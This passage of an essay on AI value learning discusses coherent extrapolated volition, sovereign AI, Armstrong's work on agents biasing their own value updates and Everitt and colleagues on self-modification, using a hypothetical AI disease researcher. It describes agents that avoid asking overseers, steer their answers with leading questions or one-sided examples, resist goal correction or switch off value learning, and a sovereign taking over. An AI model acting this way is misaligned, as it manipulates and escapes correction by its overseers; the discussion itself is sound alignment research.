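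Carlsmith's argument makes the problem of new concepts less urgent but does not solve it. A system that leaves the important decisions to people does not have to value every discovery correctly. But the disease researcher could be honest, obey every instruction and not seek power, and still recommend the wrong programme because nobody knew that an instruction was needed.

### Endorsing a process instead of an answer

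People who don't know what they would think of a discovery may still agree on how to find out. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act on those wishes where they agreed.

Requiring agreement is a safeguard that Conitzer's council of ant experts did not have. Suppose the disease researcher could model how a thousand people would react after learning all about the two types. If 950 of them would treat the same group first, it could recommend that programme with some confidence. If they split 520 to 480, more information would not be enough to settle the question, and the researcher could leave the decision to the patients and doctors. Someone would have to decide beforehand how much agreement was enough.

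The extrapolation is the weak step. If no human can learn a concept, the system has to imagine people with altered minds, and different alterations could lead to different wishes, as they did for the ants. Even when people can learn a concept, they may see it differently depending on how they learn it. For example, they may think one type of multiple sclerosis is more serious if they first hear that it causes new lesions faster, but think the other type is more serious if they first hear that it begins with shrinkage of the brain. The system would have to choose which fact its imaginary people learn first.

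Byrnes's objection is more practical. He doesn't know how to turn a complicated description, such as what an idealised version of humanity would want, into the goal of a brain-like AI system. Carlsmith objects to the kind of system that would result, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI. Its values would be so good that people could safely let it shape the future without being able to correct it. Carlsmith thinks a sovereign may be much harder to build than a system that follows instructions, and that even one with perfect values would have reason to take over the world. He would rather people had safe, very capable AI assistants to help them decide whether to build a sovereign at all.

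Most people already endorse this kind of process when they leave the world to their children. They expect their descendants to face things they can't now imagine and to reach some conclusions they would dislike. Byrnes describes the dilemma this creates. If people make some of today's values permanent, such as opposition to torture, they rule out moral progress and may be left with rules that fail as the world changes. If they make none permanent, they can't predict what later generations, or AI systems, will want. He leans towards the second option, since human societies already live that way, and hopes that a system with good values would use its foresight to protect them.

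People have reasons to trust their descendants that might not apply to AI. Children are born with human bodies and instincts, spend years learning from adults, and gain power slowly enough for older people to object. History offers some support for trusting this process, since people came to reject slavery. But those who call this progress are judging the process by values it gave them, and any process that changed people's values in this way would look successful to them afterwards.

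One commenter suggested that an AI system could predict where a series of changes to its values would lead, and refuse to begin if the result was torture. This would prevent outcomes that people already recognise as terrible, but not those that are terrible in a way nobody can yet describe, because the system would judge the result by its original values.

### An agent that biases its own updates

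A system that refits its values starts with values that may affect what it is willing to learn. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) shows this with an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It considers the two equally likely to be right, and it has time to bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask its programmers which it should do, and it has worked out that they will answer "cakes".

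If the agent asks, it will come to value only cakes and will bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths:

0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the agent avoids the question, even though it knows what the answer would be. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would go to great lengths to ask, and would give up something of value to make sure it was told "cakes".

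The disease researcher could have the same incentive. Suppose it thinks there is an equal chance that only the first type of patient matters or only the second, and it can treat either 1,000 patients of the first type or 3,000 of the second. If it expects doctors to choose the first type, asking them has an expected value of 1,000, while treating the second type without asking has an expected value of 1,500.

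Armstrong's solution is to require that no action can change the agent's expected view of what is right:

E[P(u is right) after action a] = P(u is right), for every set of values u and every action a

Under a rule Armstrong calls "conservation of expected ethics", an agent that expects to hear "cakes" must already believe the answer is "cakes", so it gains nothing by not asking. An agent that doesn't know the answer can still learn, because it may become certain either way.

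The rule does not cover some cases where facts and values mix. Suppose the agent knows that it can produce either cakes or deaths, three of one or one of the other, but not which is easier. It will find out before it acts and will produce the easy one, which has a 0.5 chance of being right, so it expects 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If someone were about to tell it that the hard one is right, it would expect only 1, so it would rather not hear this, even though cakes and deaths would remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore extends the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He is not sure how to build an agent that satisfies the extended rule, or whether the rule is too strict to be useful.

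He also lists ways an agent could influence the answers it gets. It could ask when people are tired, use leading questions, or exploit words that it uses differently than they do. The last would be especially easy with a machine-only concept, because people would learn the concept from the system asking for their opinion. For example, the disease researcher could teach doctors about the two types using only the saddest cases of one of them. The doctors would then sincerely give the answer the system had steered them toward.

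Armstrong's other solution is to compensate the agent for changing its values. Suppose it now pursues u and its programmers tell it to switch to v. Its score becomes:

v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not)

If the agent expects a utility of 1.5 from keeping its present values and 1 from the new ones, it receives a bonus of 0.5 for switching. It then expects 1.5 either way, so it has no reason to block the change or bring it about. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other agents without one. It would also sacrifice anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain now. The method also doesn't determine which values the programmers should give it.

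### When changing a goal is harmless

A sufficiently capable system might be able to rewrite its goal directly. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that the danger of this depends on how the agent evaluates its plans. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a computer program and finds a bug that lets it change its goal so that every position counts as a win.

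| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|
| By the goal it would have afterwards | Uses it, and no longer cares about chess |
| By its present goal, ignoring how the change would affect its later moves | Has no preference, so it may damage itself by accident |
| By its present goal, taking its later moves into account | Leaves its goal alone, because it would otherwise play worse |

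Only the last kind of agent is safe. *Model-based Utility Functions* had already shown that an agent will not change its goal if it makes such changes only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so their agent may choose freely between equally good options, and any change it makes to itself will still serve its original goal.

This makes the change harmless to the original goal, which is not always what people want. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will resist correction if its designers made a mistake in the goal. An agent meant to learn its values by changing its goal over time will have an incentive to switch the learning off. An AI disease researcher of this kind, built to count every patient with the disease equally, would have a reason to stop doctors from teaching it that the two types mattered differently.

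The theorem also doesn't cover an ontological crisis. Everitt and colleagues define the agent's goal in terms of its actions and observations, so the goal still applies whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. But De Blanc's temperature agent can't use its present goal to evaluate possible replacements, because it no longer knows what that goal refers to.

Someone else would have to choose the replacement, and the agent would probably have to explain the options to them. Developers could reduce the risk of bias by having a separate system teach people the new concept, without telling it which option the agent preferred. That would help less if both systems had learned from the same data, since they might then treat the same differences as worth mentioning.
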